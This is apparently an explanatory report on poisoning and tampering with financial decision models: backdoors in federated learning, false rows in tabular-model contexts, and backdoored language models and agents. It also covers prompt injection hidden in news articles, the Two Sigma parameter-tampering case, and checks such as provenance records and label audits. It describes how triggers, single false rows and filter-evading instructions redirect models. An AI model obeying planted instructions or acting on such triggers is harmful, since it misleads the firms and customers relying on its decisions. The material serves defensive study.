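The simplest case assumes that the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To score an application without submitting it to the model, the bank picks two random points on a straight line with it and has the model score both. If the points are 2 and 4 units from the application in the same direction and score 0.20 and 0.30, the line through these values gives 0.10 at the application itself. The bank repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers have little effect. The number of queries does not depend on the number of inputs,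 and the bank needs no labelled data.

The method loses accuracy because the two points are usually far away and extending the line magnifies their errors. With 60 inputs, the theorem guarantees an answer within 0.05 only if the supplier's model is almost always within about 0.00004 of the recorded outcome. No model of loan defaults comes close to that, since the outcome is either 0 or 1. An improved version tolerates random noise in the outcomes and magnifies errors less. But a bank with 50,000 past loans and a roughly linear relationship could easily fit its own linear model instead of using the supplier's.

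Another version covers shallow decision trees, which are more like the models banks use. It queries the supplier's model to find out which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their effects from the bank's own data. This produces a new model that does not depend on the supplier's malicious choices. However, the proof assumes that all inputs are yes-or-no and that every combination is equally likely, whereas income, age and past debts are related in real loan data. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work in practice. It also discusses a parallel study in which Christiano, Hilton and colleagues treat the problem as a game between attacker and defender and prove that defence is possible in some cases but not in others.

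### Training jointly with other firms

In federated learning, several firms train one model without sharing their data. A group of banks might do this to detect fraud that moves between them. In each round, a central server sends the current model to every bank. Each bank trains it on its own customers' records and returns only the changes to the parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates, often by averaging them, and starts the next round.

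The server never sees the training rows, so it cannot check whether a dishonest bank has poisoned its own data. The bank can also alter its update directly. If the server averages updates from ten banks and the other nine submit changes of roughly zero for a parameter, the dishonest bank can raise that parameter by about 0.5 by submitting a change of 5.

A simple defence, called norm clipping, shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, the dishonest bank in this example could move the parameter by at most 0.1 a round. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, used a dataset of handwritten characters to test clipping and adding a small amount of random noise. Both reduced the effect of backdoors without harming overall performance. Without a defence, the attack's success depended largely on the share of dishonest participants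 and the complexity of the task they targeted. Attackers can get around clipping by keeping each update within the limit (*Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, 2020), or they can wait until late in training, when the honest updates have become small (*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, 2025).

Colluding firms are a greater threat than a single one. In a well-known attack, each dishonest participant uses one piece of the trigger, and many papers attribute the attack's success to this splitting. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, found that nobody had compared this attack with one in which the same number of attackers all use the complete trigger. They made that comparison in 875 training runs on images. Adding attackers raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed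 the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points. In one setting, a single attacker who submitted poisoned updates four times did almost as well as four attackers. A banking consortium therefore has reason to limit the total influence of any one member, including a member that takes part under several names.

Splitting a trigger into pieces changes what a tester should look for. In models trained on separate pieces, the best single piece was typically 86% as effective as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete version. A test that tries only the full trigger would miss that single pieces also work. Defences that filter suspicious updates worked about equally well against both kinds of attack. A repair method that reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it was less effective against split triggers with pieces in the corners of the image. After the repair,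 those backdoors still succeeded 23 percentage points more often than complete ones.

Expelling a dishonest member may not remove the backdoor it planted. Lian and colleagues cite one attack that, after 120 rounds of honest training, still succeeded 99.5% of the time on handwritten digits and 57.8% of the time on traffic signs. Twelve of the nineteen attack studies they reviewed did not measure what happened after the attackers stopped.

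These figures would probably differ for loan data, where a trigger is a set of column values rather than a mark in the corner of an image. The attackers' share of the updates is more likely to matter in both cases, because its effect results from how the server combines the updates.

Firms can also train a model jointly when they hold different information about the same customers, as a bank and a phone company might. Usually only one of them has the labels. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* reports that a participant without labels can still plant a backdoor, although defences applied when the server combines the participants' contributions block it more easily.

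## Language models and other pretrained models that decide from supplied context

A bank that builds its own scorecard fits it entirely to the bank's past loans. A pretrained model has already been trained on very large amounts of data, mostly unrelated to the bank's customers. The bank can adapt this model in two ways. It can fine-tune the model by continuing the training on a smaller set of its own examples, which changes the parameters. Or it can leave the parameters unchanged and supply examples or documents, known as the context, with each case it wants the model to decide.

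An attacker can therefore poison the developer's data, the fine-tuning examples or the context. A change to the context takes effect at the next decision and leaves the model file untouched.

### Models that take a table as context

Language models use text as context, while tabular foundation models use labelled rows. A lender can give a tabular model a few thousand past loans with known outcomes and one new application, and the model returns a probability of default in a single calculation, without being fitted to those loans. Its developer has already trained it, mostly on artificial tables generated by random cause-and-effect rules, to infer a missing label from whatever labelled rows it receives.

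The amount of data these models accept has grown quickly. The first version of TabPFN, a family of models that Prior Labs now develops, took 1,000 rows and 100 features. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version that takes a million rows and 6,000 features. The company reports first place on seven benchmarks, but on one of them tuned neural networks still did better with large tables and with test rows from a later period than the training rows. The second case applies to lenders, who always predict for a later period.

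Alparslan (2026) points out in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* that some data platforms now run these models directly on the table where a firm keeps its records. Alparslan distinguishes a frozen context, which the firm fixes once and reuses, from a live one, which comes from a table that people are still writing to. False rows must enter a frozen context before the firm fixes it, much as they must enter a training table before training. In a live context, they can affect the next case.

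### A trigger in ten rows out of 2,000

Two studies from November 2026 measured how well context poisoning works. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the context of two older models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. The models had to tell attacks from harmless traffic in two public network traffic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. Each context held 2,000 labelled rows. The researchers inserted a trigger into 10 of them (0.5%) and labelled those rows harmless.

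They then added the trigger to attack traffic. TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of it as harmless on CIC-IDS2017 and 100% on N-BaIoT, and TabICL classified 99.7% as harmless on both. Accuracy on ordinary CIC-IDS2017 traffic was still at least 99.8% when the researchers poisoned 20% of the context.

The main trigger was easy to spot because it set the chosen features to ten standard deviations above their average. The task was also easy, with all the models close to perfect on clean data, so the figures may not apply to loans. The study reports a success rate of 0% against XGBoost, but the researchers trained it only on clean rows, so this result doesn't show that XGBoost resists poisoning. The backdoor experiments on tables described earlier show that it can learn a trigger.

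Attackers with less freedom were much less effective. When Nassiri and colleagues changed labels without adding a trigger, accuracy fell noticeably only at the highest rate they tried, 20%, and mainly for TabICL, which dropped to 88.2% on CIC-IDS2017. They also simulated an attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows enter the context. Filling up to 20% of the context with the rows closest to the opposite class did no systematic harm, though other ways of choosing rows might.

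### One false copy of one case

Alparslan tested a simpler attack on two current models, TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2. He took a case that the model classified correctly, copied it with the wrong label, and put the copy into the context in place of a randomly chosen row. A loan officer could do something similar by recording an invented past loan, marked as repaid, with the exact details of a weak application about to come in.

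The experiment covered 1,480 cases from 30 public tables, with at most 2,400 context rows each. The figures below are the percentages of correct decisions that the false copies reversed, on average and for three tables of financial data.

| Data | TabICLv2, 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | TabPFN-3.5, 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 tables | 53 | 79 | 94 | 65 | 90 | 97 |
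| Credit | 3 | 20 | 90 | 15 | 39 | 73 |
| Card payments | 55 | 93 | 100 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| Polish companies | 65 | 98 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

One copy among 2,400 rows is a poisoning rate of about 0.04%. The models ranked all other cases almost as well as before, so a test of overall performance would not reveal the attack. Correctly labelled copies reversed only one correct decision in the whole study, and a single such copy corrected 79% of TabICLv2's wrong decisions and 84% of TabPFN-3.5's, so the damage came from the false label rather than the duplication.

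A single copy reversed a smaller share of correct decisions on the credit table than on most other tables. The models were also less accurate on the credit table than on most others, but that alone doesn't explain the difference. On another table where they were about as accurate, one copy reversed 72% of TabICLv2's correct decisions and all of TabPFN-3.5's. Four copies reversed at least 98% of the correct credit decisions in both models.

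Alparslan chose the tables partly because both models did well on them, and all the tables had only numerical columns. He also kept the contexts small, although TabPFN-3.5 accepts a million rows, so the experiment does not show how many copies an attacker would need in a large bank's table.

### Why false context acts like poisoned training data

For a model that a bank trains, the score for an applicant x is

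f(x; θ(D ∪ P)),

where θ(D ∪ P) again stands for the parameters trained on the clean table D and the attacker's rows P. For a model with a context C, it is

f(x, C ∪ P; θ),

where the parameters θ stay fixed. The false rows have moved from the training step to the input, but they still serve as examples of what happened to similar people. The model has no way to check whether a recorded outcome is true. Alparslan describes the resulting error as a sound inference from forged evidence.

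The last step of TabPFN-3.5 shows how this works. It gives each context row j a weight aⱼ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes

p = Σ aⱼ yⱼ,

where yⱼ is 1 if that borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. The predicted default probability p is therefore a weighted vote by past borrowers. An exact copy of the applicant usually gets the largest weight of any single row.

Among the decisions that one copy reversed, rows with the wrong label held 11% of the weight on average before the attack. Afterwards, the copy held 31% and genuine rows with the wrong label held 45%. Adding the copy also increased the weight on those genuine rows because the network computes the weights from the whole context, including the labels. Among the decisions that three copies reversed, the copies together held 72%, genuine rows with the wrong label held 24%, and rows with the correct label held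 4%.

These averages suggest that a lender's cut-off would affect how hard the attack is. Alparslan counted a decision as reversed when the wrong answer's probability passed 50%, but the lender in the first section approves only applicants with a default risk below 10%. One false "repaid" row would typically lower a bad applicant's predicted risk to 23%, which is still too high for approval, while three rows would lower it to 4%. Getting a good applicant refused would be easier, because the predicted risk would only have to rise above 10%.

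TabICLv2 reaches its answer differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), from the bank Morgan Stanley, found that a simple rule reproduces most of its predictions. The rule averages the model's internal representations of the rows in each class (each representation is a long list of numbers) and assigns a new case to the class with the nearest average. One false row among thousands should barely move an average, and Alparslan's measurements confirm this. Instead, the false row turns the representation of the new case towards the average of the wrong class. He observed this shift without intervening in the model, so the exact cause is still unknown.

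Biloš and colleagues also tried a broader attack that reversed the labels of the context rows closest on average to all the others. This lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points. A false copy of one case does far more damage to the prediction for that case but has almost no effect on other predictions.

Conventional models can also be sensitive to a single false row. Alparslan trained three of them on the same poisoned tables. One false copy reversed 98.7% of correct decisions by a random forest, 52% by CatBoost (a gradient-boosted model), and 1.8% by a logistic regression. One row among thousands hardly moves a logistic regression's single set of weights, whereas a random forest can isolate it in its own branch. The logistic regression, the simplest model, was by far the hardest to manipulate this way but also the least accurate on clean data.

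### A false row that disappears afterwards

With a live context, an attacker can insert a false row just before the decision and delete it just after. The parameter file still matches the one the bank approved, and anyone who reruns the case gets the right answer. A frozen baseline of the model would not help without a saved copy of the context the model used, so Alparslan recommends logging the context behind every prediction.

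A live context also removes the wait between steps of a gradual manipulation. The fraudster who raised a detector's cut-off by 5% a week had to wait for each retraining. If the bank adds accepted payments to a live context, labelled as legitimate, each one can influence the decision on the next.

The attacker needs to know the details of the case and be able to add a row with an outcome to the context. An employee may be able to do this, but a customer usually cannot. An exact copy is easy to find. Alparslan searched the context for rows identical to the new case and found every false copy, but the check also flagged an average of 2% of ordinary cases. A row that differs by a few pounds would pass this check, though he did not test how well such a row works.

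Some systems retrieve only the rows of a larger table that are most similar to the new case. They would certainly select an exact copy of that case, but the copy would then compete with the genuine rows most like it. Alparslan leaves testing this to later research.

### The 250-document experiment

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from very large collections of text. Much of this text comes from the public web, where outsiders can add to it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much text an attacker would have to add to manipulate a model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text,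 up to 260 billion tokens.

The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured the effect by perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the i-th one. A text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a series of draws from 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a success.

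With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their number mattered far more than their share. This fits the earlier example of the £7,310 loans, because clean text that never contains the trigger does little to contradict what the model learns about it.

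A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is poorly suited to covertly manipulating a bank, because staff would notice the output. It also requires the model to learn very little. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant. In a separate test, they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect.

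### Poisoned fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to what a bank does itself. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. Success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. For the Llama model, this held even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000, and the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger. Both models are several generations behind those available in late 2026, so the result is evidence about the method more than about current products.

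*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the number of poisoned examples in such attacks in the tens, based on earlier research on small, carefully chosen triggers.

If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, a bank cannot counter them by collecting more clean data. A rule limiting each contractor to 1% of the examples would still let one contractor supply 1,000 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data, but say researchers know less about how feasible an attack through contractors would be.

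### What later experiments found

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* whether poison in the original training text survives later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents, language models that carry out actions on a computer. The poison made up 0.1% of the original text, and all later training data was clean.

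The backdoor survived and made the agents carry out a harmful action. When the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, the largest model took the action at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string placed in the material the agent processed, the largest model did so for 10.5%. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

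Hu and colleagues put far more poison into these models than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. In a single run with the rare trigger, they cut the poison from 0.1% of the text to 2,500 documents, still ten times the earlier number, and success fell from 20% of requests to 1.4%. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to plant a harmful action that survives later training.

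*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poison planted in public online discussions. The poison was meant to make a model prefer one named option over another, which is closer to biased financial advice than making it produce gibberish. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured option 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions removed about 60% of this effect, and more than 85% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

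Larger models thus kept less of the poison's effect in this study, but more of it in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The two groups planted different behaviours and used different later training, so it is unclear which of these explains the opposite results. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size.

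### News, retrieved documents and memory in financial systems

None of these language-model experiments involved a loan, an insurance claim or a trade, so their success rates are not estimates for a financial system. The experiments do help explain how an attack on one could work. Suppose a trading firm has a language model rate news about companies from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) and buys shares whenever the rating exceeds 0.5. An attacker could poison the fine-tuning data so that every example containing a certain unusual phrase has a rating of 1. A press release containing that phrase might then trigger a purchase, whatever else it reports.

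The attacker could also alter the news instead of the model. A false report of a takeover bid is forged evidence, like the false loan record. The model may correctly rate it as good news, and the firm still makes a bad trade. Or the attacker could hide an instruction in the article telling the model to give the top rating. This is prompt injection, which Zeng and colleagues list among the threats to financial systems that use language models. In one form, the attacker uses invisible characters or look-alike letters to get the instruction past a filter.

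Many systems search a collection of documents for each question and add the best matches to the context. An attacker then only needs to plant a document that the search will select. If a lender's system retrieves notes on similar past applications, a false note written to match an expected application could play the same role as Alparslan's false copy. The language model would also process the note's wording, so the note could contain an instruction as well as a false outcome.

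Stored memory can make the effect last longer. An agent that saves notes for later tasks may reuse a false note many times, even after someone has removed the document it came from. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors in agents through their long-term memory or the collections they search. A bank would have to find and delete the false note to undo such an attack, because restoring the original model file would leave the note in place.

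## Altered parameters in working trading models: the Two Sigma case and other recorded incidents

The best-documented case of tampering with a financial model in daily use occurred at Two Sigma Investments, a New York hedge fund firm that relies on computer models to choose its trades. One of its researchers changed the models' stored parameters rather than feeding them false training data. US authorities say the researcher, Jian Wu, made the changes secretly to raise his own pay. He has denied responsibility for the losses, and no court appears to have ruled on the charges.

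### Forecasts that overlap

A trading forecast is a predicted price change over a set time, such as a 0.5% rise in a share's price over the next week. A firm with many forecasting models has to combine their forecasts before it trades. In a simple version, it adds them up and buys $10 million of the share for each 1% of predicted rise.

Adding forecasts makes sense only if each contains information that the others lack. Otherwise the firm counts the same information twice and buys too much. Two Sigma therefore required new models' predictions to complement those of its existing models, according to Jonathan Stempel of Reuters.

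A decorrelation parameter controls how much of the overlap the firm removes from a new model's forecast. Two Sigma's exact formula is not public, but a simple one shows the principle. Let e be the combined forecast of the existing models and r the new model's raw forecast. Using past data, the firm splits r into two parts:

r = βe + u,

where βe is the part that follows from the existing forecasts and u is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with them. The forecast that the firm uses is

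f = r − λβe = (1 − λ)βe + u,

where λ is the decorrelation parameter. At λ = 1 the overlap disappears, and at λ = 0 all of it stays.

Suppose the existing models predict a rise of 0.50%, β is 0.8 and the new model's own contribution, u, is 0.10%. With λ = 1, the forecasts add up to 0.60% and the firm buys $6 million of the share. If someone sets λ to 0, the new model's forecast becomes 0.40% + 0.10% = 0.50%. The total rises to 1.00% and the firm buys $10 million, although it has no new information about the share.

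Weakening the parameter can also make a worthless model look good. Suppose u is pure noise, and the existing forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with later price movements, which is weak but can be profitable over thousands of trades. With λ = 1, the new model's forecasts have no correlation with those movements. If its raw forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with the existing ones, setting λ to 0.5 raises its correlation with price movements to about 0.028, and setting λ to 0 raises it to 0.04. All of that accuracy comes from the other models, but a manager who believes λ is still 1 will think the new model adds information the others lack, and may give it more weight.

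US authorities describe much the same effect at Two Sigma. *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises a complaint by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which alleges that Wu changed his models so that they largely copied other models, then told the firm they produced unique forecasts. Stempel adds that Two Sigma allegedly made greater use of the models because it believed they were different enough from the others.

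### A locked program with open parameters

Two Sigma kept the code of its live models in a secure file, the "Jar", which only the firm's engineers could update. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that as models needed more parameters, researchers began to store them in a database called celFS, and the code in the Jar read them from there. Researchers and various other staff could read and change this database, so people without permission to edit a model's code could still change its forecasts.

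Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019 and warned senior management. Several people, including one of the firm's two founders, proposed solutions, but the firm could not agree on one. In January 2022, a senior engineer wrote that it was dangerous to let researchers keep this access. A few months later, an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models. Staff restored them before the market opened, and Two Sigma then allowed only certain engineers to make changes. Anyone else had to submit a written request (a ticket).

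The SEC found that one researcher began altering models in November 2021. He changed the decorrelation parameters of 14 live models, which made their forecasts more similar to those of other models. According to *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields, he made dozens of unauthorised changes, and he or people reporting to him had developed all 14 models.

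The ticket system did not stop him. He submitted requests for further changes, and according to the SEC he knew that nobody would question them or review their substance. Tickets recorded a researcher's request for a new number, but the system did not require anyone to work out how it would affect the forecasts.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that, before the models' release, Wu secretly tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform in use. If so, the firm approved the models based on misleading results and then traded on altered versions of them.

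In 2023, employees noticed that Wu's models were more strongly correlated with other models than they should have been. Two Sigma investigated, and in August, about 21 months after the first change, it began monitoring the database and identified the changes. Prosecutors allege that Wu made more unauthorised changes during this period to hide the earlier ones.

The clue that exposed him was the correlation with existing forecasts, which the firm can calculate from the forecasts alone, without waiting to see how prices move. In the simplified example, setting λ to 0 raises this correlation from 0 to 0.8. It also improves the model's apparent accuracy, so a manager who watches only the model's results has no reason to worry.

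### Who gained and who lost

The altered models made Two Sigma buy and sell in different amounts and at different times than its strategies called for. As a result, some client funds and accounts did more than $400 million better, and others did $165 million worse. Our Town Downtown's *Feds Seek to Seize UES Condo from Chinese Whiz after Indictment* gives the firm's own earlier figures of $450 million in gains, some of them in funds that employees invest in, and $170 million in losses.

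According to the SEC's figures, clients as a group had a net gain of at least $235 million. Double-counting forecasts can increase profits because it makes trades larger, and larger trades earn more when the forecasts are right. The firm would therefore not have detected the problem by looking at total profit. The gains went to other accounts, so they did not offset the losses of the clients who lost money. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million.

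Wu has said that he earned $4.2 million in 2020, $2.8 million in 2021 and about $23 million in 2022, a figure that prosecutors say the manipulation inflated. Two Sigma later cancelled $8 million of performance grants, but by September 2025 it had not recovered $17.8 million of cash bonuses for 2021 and 2022. Carlton Fields points out that paying people according to how their models perform gives them a motive to tamper. It adds that funds using another firm's models should consider checking how well that firm protects them.

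### What the SEC settled and what remains alleged

The first of three separate proceedings was against the firm. On 16 January 2025, the SEC (2025) announced a settled order against a pair of Two Sigma companies. The order found that they had breached their duties to clients by failing to fix known weaknesses for more than four years, had no adequate written policies on the problem, and had failed to supervise the employee, whom the announcement does not name. The companies agreed to pay $45 million each, $90 million in total, without admitting or denying the findings. The order also covers separation agreements that discouraged departing staff from reporting wrongdoing to the regulator, so the penalty was not only for the altered models.

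The other two proceedings are against Wu. On 11 September 2025, the SEC sued him for securities fraud. It asked the court to make him give up his gains and pay a penalty, and to bar him from working with investment advisers. On the same day, prosecutors announced an indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and described him as a fugitive. No arrest, plea or verdict appears to have become public by early October 2026, so the accusations remain untested.

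Wu gave his side in a December 2023 petition to a New York court, in a case that closed in March 2024. He wanted the firm to name the employees who had spoken about him to investors and journalists, so that he could sue for defamation. The petition refers to "the changes that petitioner made", so he did not dispute having changed the models. He argued that Two Sigma had no policy covering such changes and that researchers commonly altered their own models without approval. He blamed the losses on what he called the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss* reports that he also said other people decided whether to use his models and how much weight to give them.

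The SEC's findings against the firm support part of this defence. Two Sigma left the database open for years and had no written policy to deal with the problem, which makes it harder to say which changes were unauthorised, at least before the firm introduced tickets. But weak controls are no defence to the accusations that he described copied forecasts as unique and later tried to conceal what he had done. The fact that others chose the weights does not help him much either, if they relied on false information from him.

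ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports that Wu also blamed the weak controls on a long feud between the founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. Overdeck oversaw the researchers and Siegel the engineers, and the two originally had to agree on most decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire’s Two Bitter Wars*. Wu's explanation is plausible, because a rule that moved access from researchers to engineers would have needed both men's support. The SEC's announcement does not mention the feud. The feud was still going on in August 2026, when the founders were in arbitration over who should run the firm.

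### Changing a stored number directly

If the authorities are right, Wu, an insider, tampered with the models after training to raise his own pay. He allegedly wanted to impress the people who judged the models, and the distorted trades were a side effect. The alleged scheme used no trigger and targeted no particular cases. In most experiments on poisoning and backdoors, by contrast, the attacker wants particular decisions, such as an approved loan or an unflagged payment.

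A person with the same kind of access could go after particular decisions too, and would need far less effort than someone who poisons data. A gradient-boosted loan model typically converts the sum of its trees' outputs, s, into a probability of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

In the earlier example, 15% of borrowers in the score band defaulted, and the bank refused applicants whose predicted risk was 12% or more. A probability of 15% corresponds to s = −1.73. If one tree has an end point that only these applicants reach, lowering its output by 0.27 brings s to −2.00 and the predicted risk to 11.9%, so the bank approves them. This requires changing one number instead of inventing at least 51 loans, and no other applicant's score changes.

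Neural networks are harder to edit by hand because a single weight usually affects many cases. The attacker would have to adjust several weights together and check the side effects on a copy of the model. Changing the cut-off is the simplest edit in any model, but it also changes decisions for everyone else near it.

An edited parameter may not last as long as poisoned data. When the bank retrains the loan model on a clean table, it computes new end points and the edit disappears. If the table contains false rows, they influence the new model too. But people choose some parameters instead of fitting them to data, and staff may carry an edited setting over to the next version.

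Hardware can also change a stored parameter. Computers store each parameter as a string of bits, and a failing memory chip can flip a bit by accident. An attacker can flip bits on purpose with a technique called Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows, including rows the program has no permission to change. Researchers have damaged neural networks this way in laboratory tests.

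Most bit flips are of little use to a covert attacker. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the highest of the bits that set a number's scale turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would make the output obviously wrong. Flipping the last bit changes 0.5 by less than one part in a million. The attacker has to hit particular bits between these extremes, usually while running a program on the same machine as the model. Flipping bits leaves less evidence than editing a file because it changes only the copy in working memory. The stored file still matches the approved version, and reloading the model removes the fault.

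### Few other cases on record

At least one clear account describes outsiders trying to poison a working decision model outside finance. Elie Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts since late November 2017 to skew Gmail's spam filter. They reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail, hoping the filter would learn from the false labels. The method resembles a shopper falsely telling customer support that a flagged order was honest, but its scale made it hard for Google to miss.

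Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it in 2016, after users got it to post abusive messages. The case is better known but less relevant here, because Tay made no decisions about anyone and its failure was public from the start.

No bank, insurer or public body appears to have confirmed that someone poisoned the training data of a model it used for decisions. Two Sigma seems to be the only financial case of altered parameters that a regulator has described in detail. The measured results on loans, insurance and payments all come from researchers who attacked their own models.

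This short record is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. An incident becomes known only if someone notices it, recognises it as deliberate, and makes it public. Suppose 20 firms were attacked and each attack had a 5% chance of becoming known. The chance that the public would hear of none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming known, that figure would fall to about one in a million. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the share of attacks that would become known, which nobody knows.

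There are good reasons to think that few cases of model tampering are detected and recognised as such. Two Sigma employs many people who study model behaviour, and the changes still went on for 21 months. A lender would have less evidence to work from. If a tampered model approved a few hundred bad loans, their eventual defaults could be mistaken for bad luck or the effects of a weak economy. An investigator who found false rows might record them as data errors, or as ordinary fraud by an employee, without checking how they had affected the model.

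Firms also have little reason to publicise what they find. Two Sigma was managing other people's money, and in October 2023 it told its investors about the losses. A bank that loses its own money on loans has no clients to repay, and announcing the loss would embarrass it and might help the next attacker.

Attacks may still be rare simply because criminals have easier ways to make money. Stating a false income on a form or using a stolen card requires no knowledge of how a bank trains its models. This applies mainly to outsiders, since an employee who already has permission to change a model's parameters can do so in minutes. At Two Sigma, the reward for doing so allegedly came through the firm's pay system.

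## Checking data and models before release

Poisoned rows and a supplier's backdoor are in place before a model is released, so a bank can look for them first in the training table and then in the trained model. The researcher at Two Sigma changed models that were already in use, so checks before release could not have caught those changes.

### Where the rows came from

A provenance record shows who supplied each batch of rows, when it arrived and who has changed it since. The bank also stores a hash of the batch, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A row without a recorded source or a batch whose hash no longer matches raises an alarm. Staff can also compare rows with independent records. The 100 invented loans in the score-band example would have no matching payments in the bank's ledger.

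Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, list several ways poisoned data could reach a victim. An attacker could upload it to a public platform such as Kaggle, host it on a site that imitates the original source, or bribe a data-labelling firm. If the original source publishes a hash, the bank can expose an imitation by comparing that hash with the hash of its own copy. This does not help against a bribed labelling firm, because the labels were already false when the firm delivered them. A record of which supplier provided each row is still useful in that case, because the bank can find and delete every row from a supplier that turns out to be dishonest.

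### Outlier filters

An outlier filter needs only the table. It scores each row by how unusual it is and flags the rows that pass a limit, assuming that poisoned rows look different from clean ones. Isolation Forest, a common filter, repeatedly splits the table at a random value in a random column until every row is alone, and treats rows isolated after only a few splits as unusual. Another filter, DBSCAN, finds regions where many rows lie close together and flags the rows outside them.

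Tajalli and colleagues ran Isolation Forest and DBSCAN on tables in which they had poisoned 2% of the rows with CatBack. The census table held 520 poisoned rows and 25,528 clean ones. Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows, all of them clean. DBSCAN flagged 18% of the poisoned rows and 56% of the clean ones, so it did worse than picking rows at random. On the forest table, Isolation Forest again found none of the 9,296 poisoned rows, while DBSCAN flagged 23% of them along with 14% of the clean rows. The methods missed most of the poisoned rows largely because CatBack keeps altered rows close to each column's most common value.

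Fraud that imitates a customer defeats these filters in a similar way. Suppose a customer's transfers average €600, with a standard deviation of €150. A thief who has watched the account sends €620, which is 0.13 standard deviations from the average. The customer's own €9,000 payment for a car is 56 standard deviations away. A filter that deletes the most unusual rows removes the car payment and keeps the theft. A stricter limit would delete many more honest transfers before it reached the theft.

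Paladini and colleagues tested two versions of a row filter and found no consistent benefit. One version compares each transfer with its nearest neighbours in a sample. The other uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row and then tries to reconstruct it, but reconstructs unusual rows poorly. Against attackers with limited knowledge, the average amount stolen ranged from 32% less to 46% more than without a filter, depending on the detector. The researchers attribute these differences to which customers the attacker happened to choose.

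Simple range checks are still worth running because they take little effort and catch crude triggers, such as a loan amount above the permitted maximum. Automatically deleting flagged rows is riskier in fraud data, because some of the strangest rows are real frauds that the model has to learn from.

### Label audits

In a label audit, people who did not assign the labels check a sample of rows against the original evidence, such as bank statements, and compute the share of wrong labels. A higher error rate than usual is a warning sign, as is a group of errors that all favour the same broker. The audit works only if the evidence still exists and the attacker has not altered it too.

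Widespread flipping is easy to find this way. The attack that nearly halved an insurance fraud model's recall flipped 5% of the labels, according to Zeng and colleagues. A random sample of 60 rows from such a table would include at least one flipped label with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

A single wrong label might be an honest mistake, so the auditors would then check a larger sample.

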